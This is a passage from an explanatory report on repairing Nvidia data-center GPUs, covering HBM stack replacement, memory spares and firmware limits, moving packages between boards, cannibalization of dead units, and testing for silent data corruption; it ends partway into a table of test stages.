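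The surrounding material is as much of a problem as the joints. *2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package* (Yip, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) describes test packages that the chip designer MediaTek built with HBM2E. One layer of underfill lies between the chips and the interposer, and another between the interposer and the substrate. A hard molding compound fills the gaps between the processor and the memory stacks. The interposer was originally 100 micrometers thick, about as thick as a sheet of paper.

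### What replacing one stack would involve

Removing the heat sink exposes the tops of an H100's memory stacks, but the repairer would first have to free the failed stack from the resin beside and beneath it. SMT007 Magazine's *Knocking Down the Bone Pile* (2021) describes four ways to remove an underfilled part from an ordinary circuit board. Technicians most often heat the part until its solder melts and then twist it loose. They can also soften the resin with a solvent, burn the part away with a laser or cut it away with a precision mill.

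All four can cause damage even on a circuit board. Twisting can tear off the contacts or shift neighboring parts, and the softened resin can push molten solder out of place. A solvent does not easily reach resin in the middle of the part. Inside a GPU package, it could also damage the resin under the processor.

Milling looks like the best option for a failed stack, because the stack is already worthless and the neighboring joints stay cool. But the cut has to be accurate. Before HBM4, the height limit for a stack was 720 micrometers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*. The mill would have to remove nearly all of that and stop just above the interposer, whose finest wiring is near the surface. Cutting 50 micrometers too deep would take the mill halfway through an interposer like MediaTek's and ruin the package.

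The later steps need heat, which bends the package because its materials expand at different rates. For each degree of warming, the silicon interposer grows by about 4 parts per million and the substrate by about 15. Yip and colleagues measured a bulge of 198 micrometers in one of their packages at room temperature and a curve of 153 micrometers in the opposite direction at 250°C. An H100 package is smaller and should bend less, but a repairer would heat one part of it more than the rest, which adds further stress.

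Heat can also crack the resin. One of MediaTek's two designs had cracks at the corners of the interposer after 200 temperature cycles, and Yip and colleagues found that such cracks can spread into the substrate. MediaTek solved the problem with a thinner interposer and taller joints below it. A repair would add only a few cycles, but they would exceed the test's maximum of 125°C, and the package might already have been in use for years.

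After removing the old stack, the repairer would have to clean thousands of contacts. On a circuit board, technicians remove old solder with copper braid and a broad soldering tip, but that method would not work on contacts 55 micrometers apart, less than the width of many human hairs. Any resin left on a contact could keep the new joint from forming.

The replacement stack has to match the old one in generation, capacity, height and speed. Export controls block most legal supply to China. A salvaged stack would need new solder on each of its joints, and the metal stencils that workshops use for reballing are far too coarse for them.

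The repairer would then have to position the new stack to within a few micrometers. Factories do this under much better conditions. *Module Stress Reduction for 2.5D TSV Based Heterogeneous Package* describes the usual order of assembly, in which manufacturers attach the chips while the interposer is still part of a wafer, then cut out the module and mount it on the substrate. A repairer would have to work on a module that is already on its substrate, with other chips close by. The heat must melt the new stack's solder without disturbing those chips. Fresh underfill must then fill the gap under the stack without leaving large voids, and harden.

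The new memory must also work with the old GPU. An HBM2E stack has a test port for checking its connections and memory cells, but Micron explains that the port's central control is in the processor. A workshop would need software that can operate that control. If the factory had bypassed a broken connection to the old stack, the workshop would also have to set up the same bypass on the new stack or remove it from the processor, because the two must match.

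### Rework in factories and laboratories

Micron states that rework "is not possible on a silicon interposer". It says that without built-in repair features, one bad joint would force the manufacturer to scrap the processor and all the memory stacks. Micron promotes those features in the same document, so it has some reason to stress how much would be lost without them.

Nvidia's purchasing policy supports the claim, however. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Updates Policy, Requires Full Testing of HBM Stacks* (2025), which cites the South Korean outlet TheElec, reports that memory makers had been sending stacks to packaging plants without testing them. Since one faulty stack could ruin a whole package, Nvidia began requiring full testing first. It would have had less reason to do so if the plants could replace a bad stack cheaply. The report that the stacks went untested is probably exaggerated,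 because Micron describes its stacks as known to be good when they ship. Nvidia's large profit margins explain the H100's high price better than losses from ruined packages, which TheElec suggests as a possible cause.

Physicists have replaced chips that have thousands of tiny joints, though under easier conditions. The Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland built detector modules for the CMS experiment at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Each module had up to 16 readout chips, and each chip had 4,160 pixels measuring 100 by 150 micrometers. König, Hörmann and colleagues report in *Building CMS Pixel Barrel Detectur Modules* that 60 of the institute's 71 chip replacements succeeded, or 85 percent.

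*Development of an Indium Bump Bond Process for Silicon Pixel Detectors* describes how to replace a faulty chip. A vacuum holds the module on a heated plate while a heated tool comes down onto the chip. When the indium solder is hot enough, the tool grips the chip by suction and lifts it off. Staff adjust the temperature and speed so that the solder stays on the sensor, then put a new chip in the gap and melt the solder again.

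The Swiss institute replaced chips with thousands of microscopic joints, so Micron's "not possible" is too strong if it means that nobody can do this. But the institute's modules had wider joint spacing than HBM and no resin yet. The staff replaced chips before gluing the module to its base, and the process paper says repair is impossible after that. They also had a special tool and many modules to practice on, and König and colleagues report that results improved steadily during production.

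Their replacements had either fewer than 12 bad joints or about 1,000. At the better rate, an HBM2E stack would have up to 18 bad joints, of which about five would carry signals. The stack's spare lines could probably cover five failures if they were spread out, but not the hundreds expected at the worse rate.

In another example, described in a press release on PresseBox, the electronics manufacturer AEMtec turned to the equipment maker Finetech to replace faulty chips on a ceramic module. The module had 16 chips, each 5 by 15 millimeters, with gaps of half a millimeter between them, and the faulty ones had to be replaced without disturbing the others. This was also rework during production, on parts that had not yet passed their tests.

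Future memory may be even harder to replace. HBM4 still uses solder joints, but Semiconductor Engineering expects HBM5 and later generations to use hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly. Adeia's *Reworkable Die to Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes* describes a way to replace a chip soon after bonding, while the bond is still weak. Adeia develops hybrid bonding and has an interest in presenting it as repairable, but even this method would not help with a chip that fails after years of use.

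Laboratories can remove a memory stack from a finished accelerator. TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines a 12-layer Micron stack extracted from a B300, both in cross-section and layer by layer. Neither the stack nor the rest of the package had to work afterward, but a repairer needs the rest of the package to survive, and anyone reusing the stack needs it to survive too.

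### Ensei's advertised stack replacement

Ensei, the company that advertises repairs in Japan, claims to do "BGA rework to replace individual HBM stacks" in the H100 and H200. BGA (ball-grid array) rework is a suitable method for moving a whole GPU package, which has solder balls about a millimeter apart. It is unsuitable for an individual stack because the joints are roughly 20 times closer together and have hardened resin between them.

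Ensei also offers to send an engineer with tools and parts to a customer's data center, and it does not exclude memory work from this service. An engineer can bring a soldering station and a microscope, but replacing a stack would require a machine that can place it to within micrometers, a clean workspace, and equipment for applying and curing resin. Ensei may have access to such equipment in Japan, but it does not mention any.

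Ensei promises customers X-ray images and test results, so it should have good evidence if it has ever replaced a stack. Its advertisement shows none. X-rays from before and after the repair, along with a long test under load, would be useful evidence. Serial numbers would be even better, because each of Micron's HBM2E stacks has a unique one that the processor can read. If the stack's serial number changed while the processor's stayed the same, that would show that someone had replaced the stack.

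A workshop might honestly describe some easier jobs as memory repair. HBM exchanges data with the processor inside the package, but it gets its power from the board through the solder balls under the package. A failed memory supply or a cracked ball could therefore make working memory appear faulty. Replacing a power stage or reballing the package would fix the fault without touching the memory stack.

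Ensei also advertises "HBM reflow", which means reheating the memory's joints. Heat may close a cracked joint, but the crack may reopen, and heat doesn't repair damaged memory cells. A unit that starts after reflow could easily pass a short test and fail later. Ensei guarantees its repairs for 90 days and will fix a returning fault for free, but owners have reason to ask for evidence that Ensei replaced a stack before paying for a replacement.

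### The allegation that buyers in China desolder HBM

In 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that Chinese buyers were obtaining HBM by removing it from other packages. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* quotes the allegation in an interview with two of the firm's analysts. In the alleged scheme, CoAsia Electronics, which SemiAnalysis calls Samsung's sole HBM distributor in Greater China, supplied HBM2E to the chip-design company Faraday. The packaging company SPIL then mounted the memory beside a cheap processor die, and Faraday shipped the packages to China. American rules restricted HBM shipped on its own but allowed packages with modest computing power.

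SemiAnalysis believed that the packages used weak solder with a low melting point so that buyers could remove the memory easily, but it did not present this as a teardown finding. The interview includes no reply from Samsung, CoAsia, Faraday or SPIL.

The firm later said the trade had probably ended. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies had supplied "non-functional chips with HBM" but that their revenue had returned to normal after SemiAnalysis exposed them. Revenue figures can reveal an unusual burst of sales, but not what the buyers did with the packages.

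Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found older HBM in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C. This teardown does not settle the matter either, because Huawei could have used memory that reached China openly. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. They estimate that all suppliers and routes together provided 13 million stacks, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910C packages.

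Even if the allegation is true, it does not show that anyone can replace a stack in an ordinary H100. The alleged packages had solder chosen for easy removal and presumably little or no underfill, while Nvidia's have to survive years of heat. The buyers also did not need to save the cheap processor or the interposer. After recovering the memory, they would have sent it to a packaging plant to be mounted in new accelerators. An H100 repairer has to save everything except the failed stack and then install a new one.

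The memory is also HBM2E, which might suit an 80 GB A100 but not an H100 SXM module, which needs HBM3. The allegation better shows how valuable loose stacks are in China. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, which would make HBM the main limit on Huawei's production. A workshop looking for loose stacks would have to compete with buyers who can put them into new accelerators.

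### Spare rows and Nvidia's limits

HBM makers and Nvidia expect some memory to fail and include spares. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on error correction, cites a Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators over two years. The study found an average of 35 errors per device per month in the HBM2 memory dies, which *RangeGuard* puts at roughly 500 times the rate for DDR4, an ordinary server memory. The comparison is rough because a broken cell in faster memory can be read more often, producing more errors from one fault. The error count is also a poor guide to how many accelerators need repair.

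HBM3 corrects many errors inside the memory die before they reach the processor. But *RangeGuard* notes that this correction misses faults farther along the path, including in solder joints and vertical connections. It can also fail when a fault corrupts too many bits at once.

The next defense is the spare rows in each memory bank. Nvidia's *Row Remapping* explains that replacing a row is permanent and does not reduce the memory available to programs. Older GPUs could instead stop using up to 64 small regions of memory, called pages.

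Nvidia's RMA policy sets two limits besides that of eight replaced rows in one bank. The GPU also reports a failure if a row it has already replaced goes bad again, even if the bank still has spares, or if it has made a total of 512 replacements for uncorrectable errors.

The limit per bank is likely to matter more than the total. By Micron's figures, five 16 GB HBM2E stacks contain 2,560 banks. Bad rows would have to be spread over at least 64 of them to reach 512 replacements without exceeding the bank limit, but nine bad rows in a single bank are enough to exceed it. If each row holds one kilobyte, as in Micron's design, 512 rows hold only half a megabyte, so an owner can lose the use of an 80 GB accelerator because a tiny amount of its memory is bad.

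A GPU that reaches a limit may keep working. An owner without a warranty might still run programs that happen to avoid the bad row, but any program that uses it could crash. Large operators are stricter. The cluster health check in Facebook Research's *row_remap* looks for pending and failed replacements, which its documentation describes as defects that require a reset or a new GPU.

### Spare connections and channels

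HBM2E has spare data lines, usually one for every eight, because a spare row cannot fix a broken connection between the memory and the processor. If a line fails, the hardware shifts its signal to the neighboring line, shifts that line's signal to the next, and so on until the last signal uses the spare. Micron's stacks can make this change temporarily, so that the manufacturer can test it, or permanently, by blowing a fuse. The stacks also have their own spare rows, which the manufacturer can activate in the same two ways.

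Chip designers can extend this method to units already in service. proteanTecs' *2.5D Packages* describes software that detects weakening HBM connections and switches to spares at the next startup. proteanTecs sells monitoring technology and presents results from another company's test chips, so this is not evidence that an H100 can do the same.

The diagnostics that Nvidia requires before a return can repair the memory of some Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. According to an Nvidia advisory on driver versions, the diagnostics can program fuses to permanently turn off faulty HBM3 channels, which are independently controlled sections of the memory. Nvidia introduced this feature partly to avoid unnecessary returns. It says the GPU can then continue operating normally, but does not say whether the repaired GPU has less usable memory.

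This is probably the best option an independent repairer has for a bad HBM3 channel, since it needs no heat and no replacement stack. Access is difficult, though, because Nvidia tells owners to ask their server vendor about the Field Diagnostic, and the vendor may refuse to help with a smuggled unit. The repair also doesn't work on every Hopper GPU or for every memory fault.

Some customers use attestation, a cryptographic check that a GPU's hardware and firmware are genuine and unaltered. A GPU with a repaired memory channel fails this check under older drivers, which don't recognize the repair. Nvidia recommends driver version 550.127.05 or later, so a workshop that sees an attestation failure should update the driver before concluding that someone has tampered with the GPU.

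Some Blackwell GPUs make similar repairs themselves. Nvidia's *RAS Repair* explains that after two row replacements in the same bank, another uncorrectable error prompts the GPU to swap the entire channel for a spare, if it has one. The GPU logs this as Xid 160 and makes the change at the next reboot, so it is worth rebooting before paying for a diagnosis. If no spare channel is available, the GPU keeps replacing rows until it reaches one of the usual limits. The same feature can replace a section of the processor's L2 cache, a small, fast memory on the die.

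### Running with less memory

When the spares run out, an alternative is to turn off the faulty part and accept less memory. Repairers already do this with gaming cards. Tom's Hardware's *Modders use jumper wires and a custom BIOS* describes an RTX 4090 whose circuit board had cracked, destroying the traces to one memory channel. The Brazilian repairers Paulo Gomes and Jefferson Silva rerouted two power lines with wire and installed a modified BIOS, the firmware that starts the card, to make the card skip the broken channel.

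The card lost 4 of its 24 GB but worked again. It completed several runs of a graphics benchmark, scoring up to 10,700. The test was short, and Gomes and Silva were avoiding broken traces rather than failed memory chips, but a card can skip a channel for either reason.

UNIKO's Hardware reports that a Chinese repair channel on Bilibili showed similar BIOS files for other cards, which turn off selected memory channels on the RTX 3060, 3070, 3080 and 3090. Nvidia's cards have checked the BIOS for a valid signature since the Pascal generation of 2016, so a repairer normally cannot install an edited file. UNIKO's Hardware did not know whether the files came from card manufacturers with access to signed versions.

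The signature is the main obstacle on data-center accelerators too. Firmware configures the GPU's memory, and the GPU rejects firmware without Nvidia's signature. To turn off one of an H100's stacks, a workshop would need a signed version made for four stacks, and none appears to be publicly available. In 2026, however, a researcher defeated the memory limits on the CMP 170HX, the mining card with the A100's chip, according to King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026). That work unlocked memory that Nvidia had disabled at the factory. It did not isolate a failed stack or show that anyone can do so on an H100.

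A four-stack H100 would be well worth having, with 64 GB of memory and more bandwidth (about 2,680 gigabytes per second) than an 80 GB A100. Nvidia could presumably let H100s with some faults run this way, since its diagnostic already turns off individual channels. Without Nvidia's help, an H100 with a dead stack is usually beyond repair, even if its processor, circuit board and other four stacks still work.

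## Taking parts from dead units

An H100 with a dead memory stack usually still has a working circuit board, and one with a burned board may still have a working GPU package. An owner with several dead units can combine their working parts, as long as the parts match and survive removal.

### What the parts are worth

The GPU package is the most valuable part and is small enough to mail. Gamers Nexus spoke to a buyer in the United States who strips graphics cards and ships only the chips to Chinese companies, in violation of American export law.

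Prices for the RTX 4090 gaming card suggest that a card is worth little without its GPU and memory chips. A reader commenting on an article by TechPowerUp (2025) reported that buyers in Singapore and Malaysia were paying about $2,500 in cash for any working 4090. The same reader reported paying $30 for one without its GPU and memory, just to reuse the white parts of its casing. This is one person's account, but the price gap is so large that the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

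A working board comes next. Bare boards cost little to make, but a workshop normally has to take its boards from donor units. BestHub's *How Much Is the PCB Inside an NVIDIA DGX A100 Worth?* puts the bare boards for a server's eight A100 SXM modules at 2,880 yuan, or 360 yuan (about $50) each. This is a rough estimate based on board area and excludes components.

Power stages and their controllers are worth less. The controllers are the more valuable of the two because they hold stored settings. SXM connectors would also be useful, but they are hard to remove intact. Coolers are worth the least, because heat sinks rarely wear out and every dead unit supplies another.

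### Moving a package to another board

Before transplanting a package, a technician should dry both the package and the board. Both absorb moisture, which can turn to steam during soldering and split their layers, so manufacturers bake damp parts for hours at around 125°C. The technician then preheats the board from below, because if only the area around the package gets hot, that area expands more than the rest and bends the board.

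The lead-free solder on modern GPUs melts at about 217°C. Once all of it has melted, the technician lifts the package straight up with a suction tool. The joints under the middle usually melt last, and if one is still solid, the lift can tear off its copper pad. A transplant requires removing the good package from its ruined board and the ruined package from the good board. Only one part has to survive each removal, so the technician can prioritize protecting it.

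Next, the technician cleans the old solder off both surfaces with flux and copper braid. Probe Repair's *Board Preparation & BGA Removal*, a workshop guide, recommends 220 to 230°C for 20 to 30 seconds, with a brief rise to 250 to 260°C if the pads are badly oxidized.

For reballing, the technician spreads flux on the package's contacts, lays a metal stencil over them, drops a solder ball into each hole and heats the balls until they stick. Probe Repair gives ball diameters of 0.45 to 0.76 millimeters, depending on the spacing. It also allows diameters to vary by up to 0.3 millimeters, which seems far too loose, since one oversized ball can keep the balls around it from touching the board.

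The technician then lines the package up with the pads, using a jig or a camera. The last step is reflow, in which the assembly warms slowly, stays above the solder's melting point for about a minute and cools slowly. The surface tension of the molten solder pulls the package into place, correcting small alignment errors. An oven filled with nitrogen produces cleaner joints because hot solder oxidizes in air. The technician can check the joints by X-ray before switching on the power.

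### Warped boards and repeated heating

Even on a gaming card, a transplant can take many attempts. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes a job by Tony of Northwest Repair, who moved the GPU, memory and firmware chip from an unrepairable RTX 4080 Super to the board of an ordinary RTX 4080. The board had come from China, where someone had warped it badly while stripping it. Tony flattened it under weights on a heated plate, then soldered the parts on.

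The card did not start, and a memory test flagged two chips. Tony took the GPU off again, found one oversized solder ball and reballed the GPU, but two data lines still did not connect. Tony removed the GPU once more and found that two corners of the board's contact area sat lower than the middle, so the solder there had never reached the GPU. Reheating the GPU under weights did not help. Tony then suspected that the board was also uneven under the two memory chips, and the card started after more work with the weights. Another twelve cards were waiting for donor boards.

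Each transplant attempt heats the chip package again. The usual industry test puts a package through a soldering oven three times. Even a transplant that works the first time brings the total to four heatings: the original assembly, the removal, the reballing and the final reflow. The solder under Tony's GPU must have melted at least eight times, so three is not a hard limit, but that package has no memory stacks inside, and the result may not apply to packages that do.

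Each heating also damages the board by weakening the bond between its copper pads and the layer below. A fine wire can replace a lost signal pad on the board, but losing a pad on the package is more serious because there is often nothing left to solder to.

### Factories that rebuild gaming cards

Chinese factories have turned this repair into a production process. 3DTested's *RTX 5090s get ready to blow with AI-focused makeovers in China* describes a video by the Bilibili creator Ajian Talk, filmed at CT, a Shenzhen company. Workers test new retail RTX 5090s and reject any with a fault. They remove the GPU and memory with industrial rework stations, clean and reball them, and fit them to a custom board only two slots wide. Machines place the components to within 15 micrometers, and nitrogen-filled ovens solder them. The finished cards have coolers that blow hot air out of the back, so eight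 fit in one server. Each card runs under test for 24 hours and goes through repeated power cycles.

The trade was already large two years earlier. A factory manager told the Financial Times that the factory took apart more than 4,000 gaming cards in December 2023, up from about 1,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Single Chinese factory reportedly repurposed over 4,000 Nvidia RTX gaming cards*. Some of these cards may have received only a new cooler, since factories were doing both kinds of conversion.

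The factories depend on a cheap supply of new boards. The Russian technician VIK-on showed Tom's Hardware a $142 kit for the RTX 4090, with a cooler and a ready-made board like the ones the Zhengzhou workshop buys. The board holds 24 memory chips instead of 12. Twelve more chips at $24 each bring the cost to $430, although VIK-on avoided buying them by taking memory from defective cards. The finished 48 GB cards sold for about $3,320 in China, while the original card's official price was $1,599, so designing a board was clearly worthwhile.

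The designers also had a good starting point because the 4090's GPU has the same pin layout as the chip in the older RTX 3080 Ti. Tom's Hardware's *Blower-style RTX 4090 48GB teardown reveals dual-sided memory configuration* likens the converted board to the RTX 3090's.

These factories show that large numbers of big GPUs can survive removal and resoldering. But their task is easier than a repairer's because they start with working cards and can discard doubtful ones. A package from a dead accelerator may have been exposed to years of heat, and the fault that killed the board may have damaged the package too. CT did not report what share of chips fail after the move.

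### Evidence for the A100 and H100

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a transplant of an A100, H100 or newer package. The closest reports are ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese firms turn to used Nvidia GPUs following Beijing H20 crackdown*, citing Digitimes, reports that companies strip down A100s and H100s and rebuild them into systems for running AI models. That could equally mean moving packages to new boards or putting whole cards or modules into different servers.

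Some unusual A100s on sale in China are also weak evidence that packages are being moved between boards. Tom's Hardware found cards with 124 computing blocks instead of 108, up to 96 GB of memory and three power connectors instead of one. Moving a package to another board would not add computing blocks, so these cards are more likely to be engineering samples.

The repair firms do not clearly offer transplants either. Reuters did not list them among the services in the Shenzhen trade. Ensei advertises reballing for the H100 and H200, which uses most of the same steps as a transplant, but it promises "no board swaps", so it apparently puts the package back on the customer's own board.

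An H100 transplant may still be possible. The RTX 5090's processor die measures about 750 square millimeters, not much less than the H100's 814. The H100's memory is in the same package as its processor, so the technician has only one part to solder, while converting a 4090 requires soldering a GPU and 24 memory chips.

The job is harder because the package's mix of materials bends when heated. NextPCB, a circuit-board maker, notes that packages with a single die warp less than those with several, but it wrongly puts the A100 in the single-die group. The A100 also has memory stacks beside its processor. MediaTek measured a total swing of about 0.35 millimeters in its test packages, which is between half and three-quarters of the diameter of a typical solder ball. An H100 package should bend less, but corner joints like the ones that failed on Tony's card are obviously at risk.

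Reflow may also melt solder joints inside the package. Nvidia's packages must survive this when the factory first mounts them, but after years of use, a crack in the resin could let the molten solder move and short two connections.

A workshop's success rate with H100s would therefore probably start well below the 99 percent that the Zhengzhou workshop reports for 4090s. It could improve with practice, ideally on packages with dead memory, which cost little and bend the same way good ones do. The B200 should be harder still because it has two dies and eight memory stacks. A technician working on a GB200 board would also have to protect a second GPU and a central processor from the heat.

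### Which parts match

The board has to suit the package. NextPCB describes the A100's and H100's module sockets as incompatible, and their memory needs different voltages, 1.2 V for the A100's HBM2E and 1.1 V for the H100's HBM3. Even within one model, the PCIe and SXM versions have different boards, and Nvidia may revise a board during production, so the best donor is a unit of the same version with the same board number. Boards from the H800 and H20, which belong to the same generation as the H100, might also work with H100 packages, but nobody seems to have published a comparison.

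Memory capacity is less of a problem than on a gaming card because the wires between the processor and HBM stay inside the package. The board does not have to match the number or size of the stacks. It only has to supply the right voltages and enough current.

Firmware is the other limit. According to Tom's Hardware, a card's firmware checks at startup that the GPU has the right device ID, so the converted 4090s need leaked, modified firmware. A transplant between two boards of the same type avoids this problem, because the technician can move the firmware chip along with the package, as Tony did. If the chip isn't moved, the unit could report the wrong serial number and might lose its record of failed memory rows.

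Signed firmware also prevents people from turning a cheaper chip into a more expensive one. niconiconi thought it unlikely that anyone could remove the CMP 170HX mining card's limits by editing its firmware. Moving the card's package to an A100 board would leave those limits in place.

Moving a good package the other way, from a 40 GB PCIe A100 to the mining card's nearly identical board, is more promising, though the workshop would have to add the parts that Nvidia left out. The card was once a cheap donor, but Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* reports that its price has passed $1,000 since its hidden memory was unlocked.

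Whole modules can have the same firmware problem. *After replacing the GPU with MetaX GPU* (2026), from the Chinese server maker H3C, describes a customer's server in which a replacement accelerator from the Chinese company MetaX did not work, and neither did a second one. It traces the fault to mismatched firmware. The spare had version 1.71.0, while the customer's other GPUs had 1.20.3. An owner who combines modules from several servers should compare firmware versions before concluding that a donor module is dead.

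### Stripped and relabeled hardware

The conversion factories leave behind thousands of cards that look complete but have no GPU or memory. An American repair shop, Northridge Fix, opened a 4090 that a customer had bought on eBay and found both missing. The Tom's Hardware article *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* reports that the shop often receives such cards, and that some sellers now ask near-normal prices to avoid making buyers suspicious.

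A card whose package has been removed is still useful to a repairer who needs a board, as long as removing the package did not warp the board. But someone who buys a dead accelerator for its package could pay thousands of dollars for an empty board, because the heat sink hides whether the package is there.

Relabeled chips are harder to detect. Northwest Repair examined a fake RTX 4090 whose maker had polished the markings off an RTX 3080 Ti's GPU and printed new ones. According to *Scam Nvidia RTX 4090 uses a relabeled RTX 3080 Ti GPU* (Tom's Hardware), the only visible difference was the position of a resistor on the package. The memory chips were counterfeits too.

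A seller could pass off a dead unit as a different model, such as an H20 as an H100, since these two probably look much alike. Software would expose this fraud immediately on a working card, but it cannot identify a dead one. The buyer should ask for photographs without the heat sink, check for flux left by earlier repair attempts and, for an expensive unit, pay only after an X-ray.

### How many units can return

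Exchanging whole modules is the simplest case. Suppose eight servers each have one dead GPU module out of eight, so none can run a job that needs all eight. The owner can use the seven good modules from one server to replace the dead ones in the others. This gives seven full servers and a spare baseboard, with the same 56 working modules as before.

Moving good packages onto good boards can raise the number of working units. Suppose an owner has 100 dead units, of which 30 have bad packages and good boards, and 70 have good packages and bad boards. If 80 percent of transplants succeed, the owner can move 30 of the good packages onto the 30 good boards and get 24 working units. If someone can make new boards for the other 40 good packages, the owner can try all 70 and get 56 working units.

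In general, with *P* good packages, *B* good boards, *N* new boards and a success rate *s*, the expected number of returning units is

*R* = *s* × min(*P*, *B* + *N*)

This assumes one attempt per package and board. If a failed attempt ruins only the package, the technician can clean the board and try another package, so all 30 donor boards would eventually return to service. With new boards, retries could at best save all 70 packages, since every working unit needs a good package.

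The result depends heavily on which part fails more often, as the table shows for 100 dead units and an 80 percent success rate.

| Bad packages | Bad boards | Units returned with donor boards only | Units returned with new boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 24 | 56 |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 70 | 30 | 24 | 24 |

New boards help only if boards fail more often than packages. If HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures, as data from large operators suggest, the last row may be more accurate, and new H100 boards would save very few units. The first row is also too optimistic if some units have both a faulty board and a faulty package.

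The price of a part can also differ from its value to this owner. In the first row, 40 good packages are idle, so another package would add nothing, but another good board would bring back 0.8 of a unit on average. If a working H100 is worth $25,000, that board is worth up to $20,000 before labor, even though a bare board might cost about $50 to make. The 32 extra units that new boards would save are worth $800,000, which limits what the owner should pay for a board design.

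A workshop could also repair some of the bad boards directly. If it fixed half of the 70 and used the 30 donor boards for the remaining packages, the owner would get 59 units back without any new boards.

The classic reliability model of such exchanges comes from *Cannibalization in multicomponent systems and the theory of reliability* (Hirsch, Meisner and Boll, 1968). As *The reliability of multicomponent systems subject to cannibalization* (Simon, 1972) summarizes it, when a part fails and there is no spare, maintainers take one of the same type from elsewhere, so that the shortage ends up where it does the least harm. If parts can move freely, the scarcest type of working part limits the number of complete units, regardless of which units the failures hit. *Generalized multicomponent systems under cannibalization* (Hochberg, 1973) extended the theory to parts that work partially, such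 as a GPU with a broken link to its neighbors.

Simon added restrictions on the exchanges, which is closer to the situation with accelerators. Suppose the 100 dead units are of two incompatible versions. The first has 25 bad packages and 15 bad boards, and the second has 5 bad packages and 55 bad boards, so the totals are still 30 and 70. The first version yields 15 matching pairs and the second yields 5, and the owner gets 16 units back instead of 24. A fleet of one version is therefore easier to keep running than a mixed fleet of the same size. *Cannibalization Policies for Multistate Systems* (1977) explored the same issue by simulating six policies, from no exchanges to unrestricted ones, on fourteen machine designs with different numbers of part types.

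### Lessons from military aircraft

These calculations leave out labor and damage, two problems the American armed forces know well from taking parts from one aircraft to repair another. GAO's *Military Aircraft* (2001), an audit for Congress, counted about 850,000 of these cannibalizations in the Navy and Air Force over five years, which took 5.3 million extra hours of work, or about six hours each. Cannibalization takes at least twice as long as a normal repair because it has four steps instead of two. Besides removing the bad part and installing a working one, mechanics must take the working part out of the donor aircraft and later replace it there.

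An owner who will never refit the donor can skip the fourth step, but the rest is still considerable work. In the eight-server example, technicians have to open all eight servers, remove seven dead modules and seven good ones, and install the good ones. They have no spare if they damage one. If each transfer has a 2 percent chance of damaging the module, there is a 13 percent chance of losing at least one of the seven and ending up with six or fewer full servers instead of seven.

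GAO found that mechanics often have to remove other parts to reach the one they need, which wears out working parts. Removing a cockpit gauge, for example, meant removing its wiring too, and the wiring needed replacement after several removals. Mechanics installed or removed one component of a jamming system 16 times across four aircraft in six days. SXM connectors are exposed to the same kind of wear. Because a salvaged part is used, it may also fail sooner than a new one.

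Some parts are not worth taking, including an accelerator's HBM stacks. How hard parts are to cannibalize depends on the design of the equipment. *A Model to Study* (Hoover, Jondrow and colleagues, 2002), a report for the Navy, cites an estimate that about a quarter of the F-16's parts are hard to cannibalize, compared with only about ten parts on the A-10.

The practice persists because it works. In a 1987 experiment that GAO describes, the Army made some helicopter units stop cannibalizing, and the share of aircraft ready to fly fell by more than 25 percent. The share recovered when the units resumed. The model by Hoover and colleagues also supports cannibalizing for an owner without resupply. As the wait for a new part grows toward infinity, mechanics have to cannibalize every time the stockroom lacks the part they need.

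The main danger is that donor units lose so many parts that nobody can restore them. Four Navy fighters had gone up to 1,756 days without flying. One lacked more than 400 parts, and reassembling it would have cost about $568,000 even with all the parts supplied. Two Air Force bases reduced both the number of stripped aircraft and the time they spent out of service by putting cannibalization under central control and having squadrons take turns providing a donor aircraft. An accelerator owner could do the same by choosing one server as the donor, recording what is removed from it, and storing dead modules whole until a workshop has determined which parts of each still work.

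## Testing a repaired unit and choosing its work

A repaired accelerator that starts and appears in the server's device list can still be faulty, because at idle it draws little current, stays cool and barely uses its memory. A marginal solder joint may open only when the board is hot, and a weak power stage may stay switched off until a program needs it. Memory errors may appear only under load, and a damaged link to neighboring GPUs may work, but slowly. Tom's Hardware reported that the cracked RTX 5090 Northwest Repair worked on started after its second wire repair, then failed again once the technician had reassembled it.

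### Wrong answers without an error

A damaged GPU can also keep running and return wrong results. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it is the hardest fault to test for. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in a data-center GPU, one at a time, while it ran 63 small test programs. About 28,000 runs hung or reported an error, but another 25,000 finished with wrong results and no warning.

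Software often looks for corruption by checking for infinities and "not a number" values, but these made up only 1 percent of the wrong values in the simulation. About half the wrong values were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers, usually with errors in the less significant digits. A tester therefore has to compare the results bit for bit with correct ones. The simulation did not measure how often repaired GPUs have such defects.

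*LLM-PRISM* (2026) attributes lasting faults of this kind to hidden flaws in the silicon, aging, and aggressive voltage and frequency settings, and notes that some appear only under high stress. After a board repair, voltage is an obvious possible cause, because a replacement power controller with slightly wrong settings might make a healthy die miscalculate.

### A test sequence

Nobody seems to have published an acceptance test for repaired accelerators. A workshop can assemble one from the checks that large operators run on their own machines and Nvidia's public test software, DCGM. Nvidia's *DCGM Diagnostics* describes four levels of testing. On an eight-GPU server of the H100's generation, the first level takes less than 2.5 seconds and the fourth takes up to two and a quarter hours.

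| Stage | Faults it can expose | Method |
|---|---|---|
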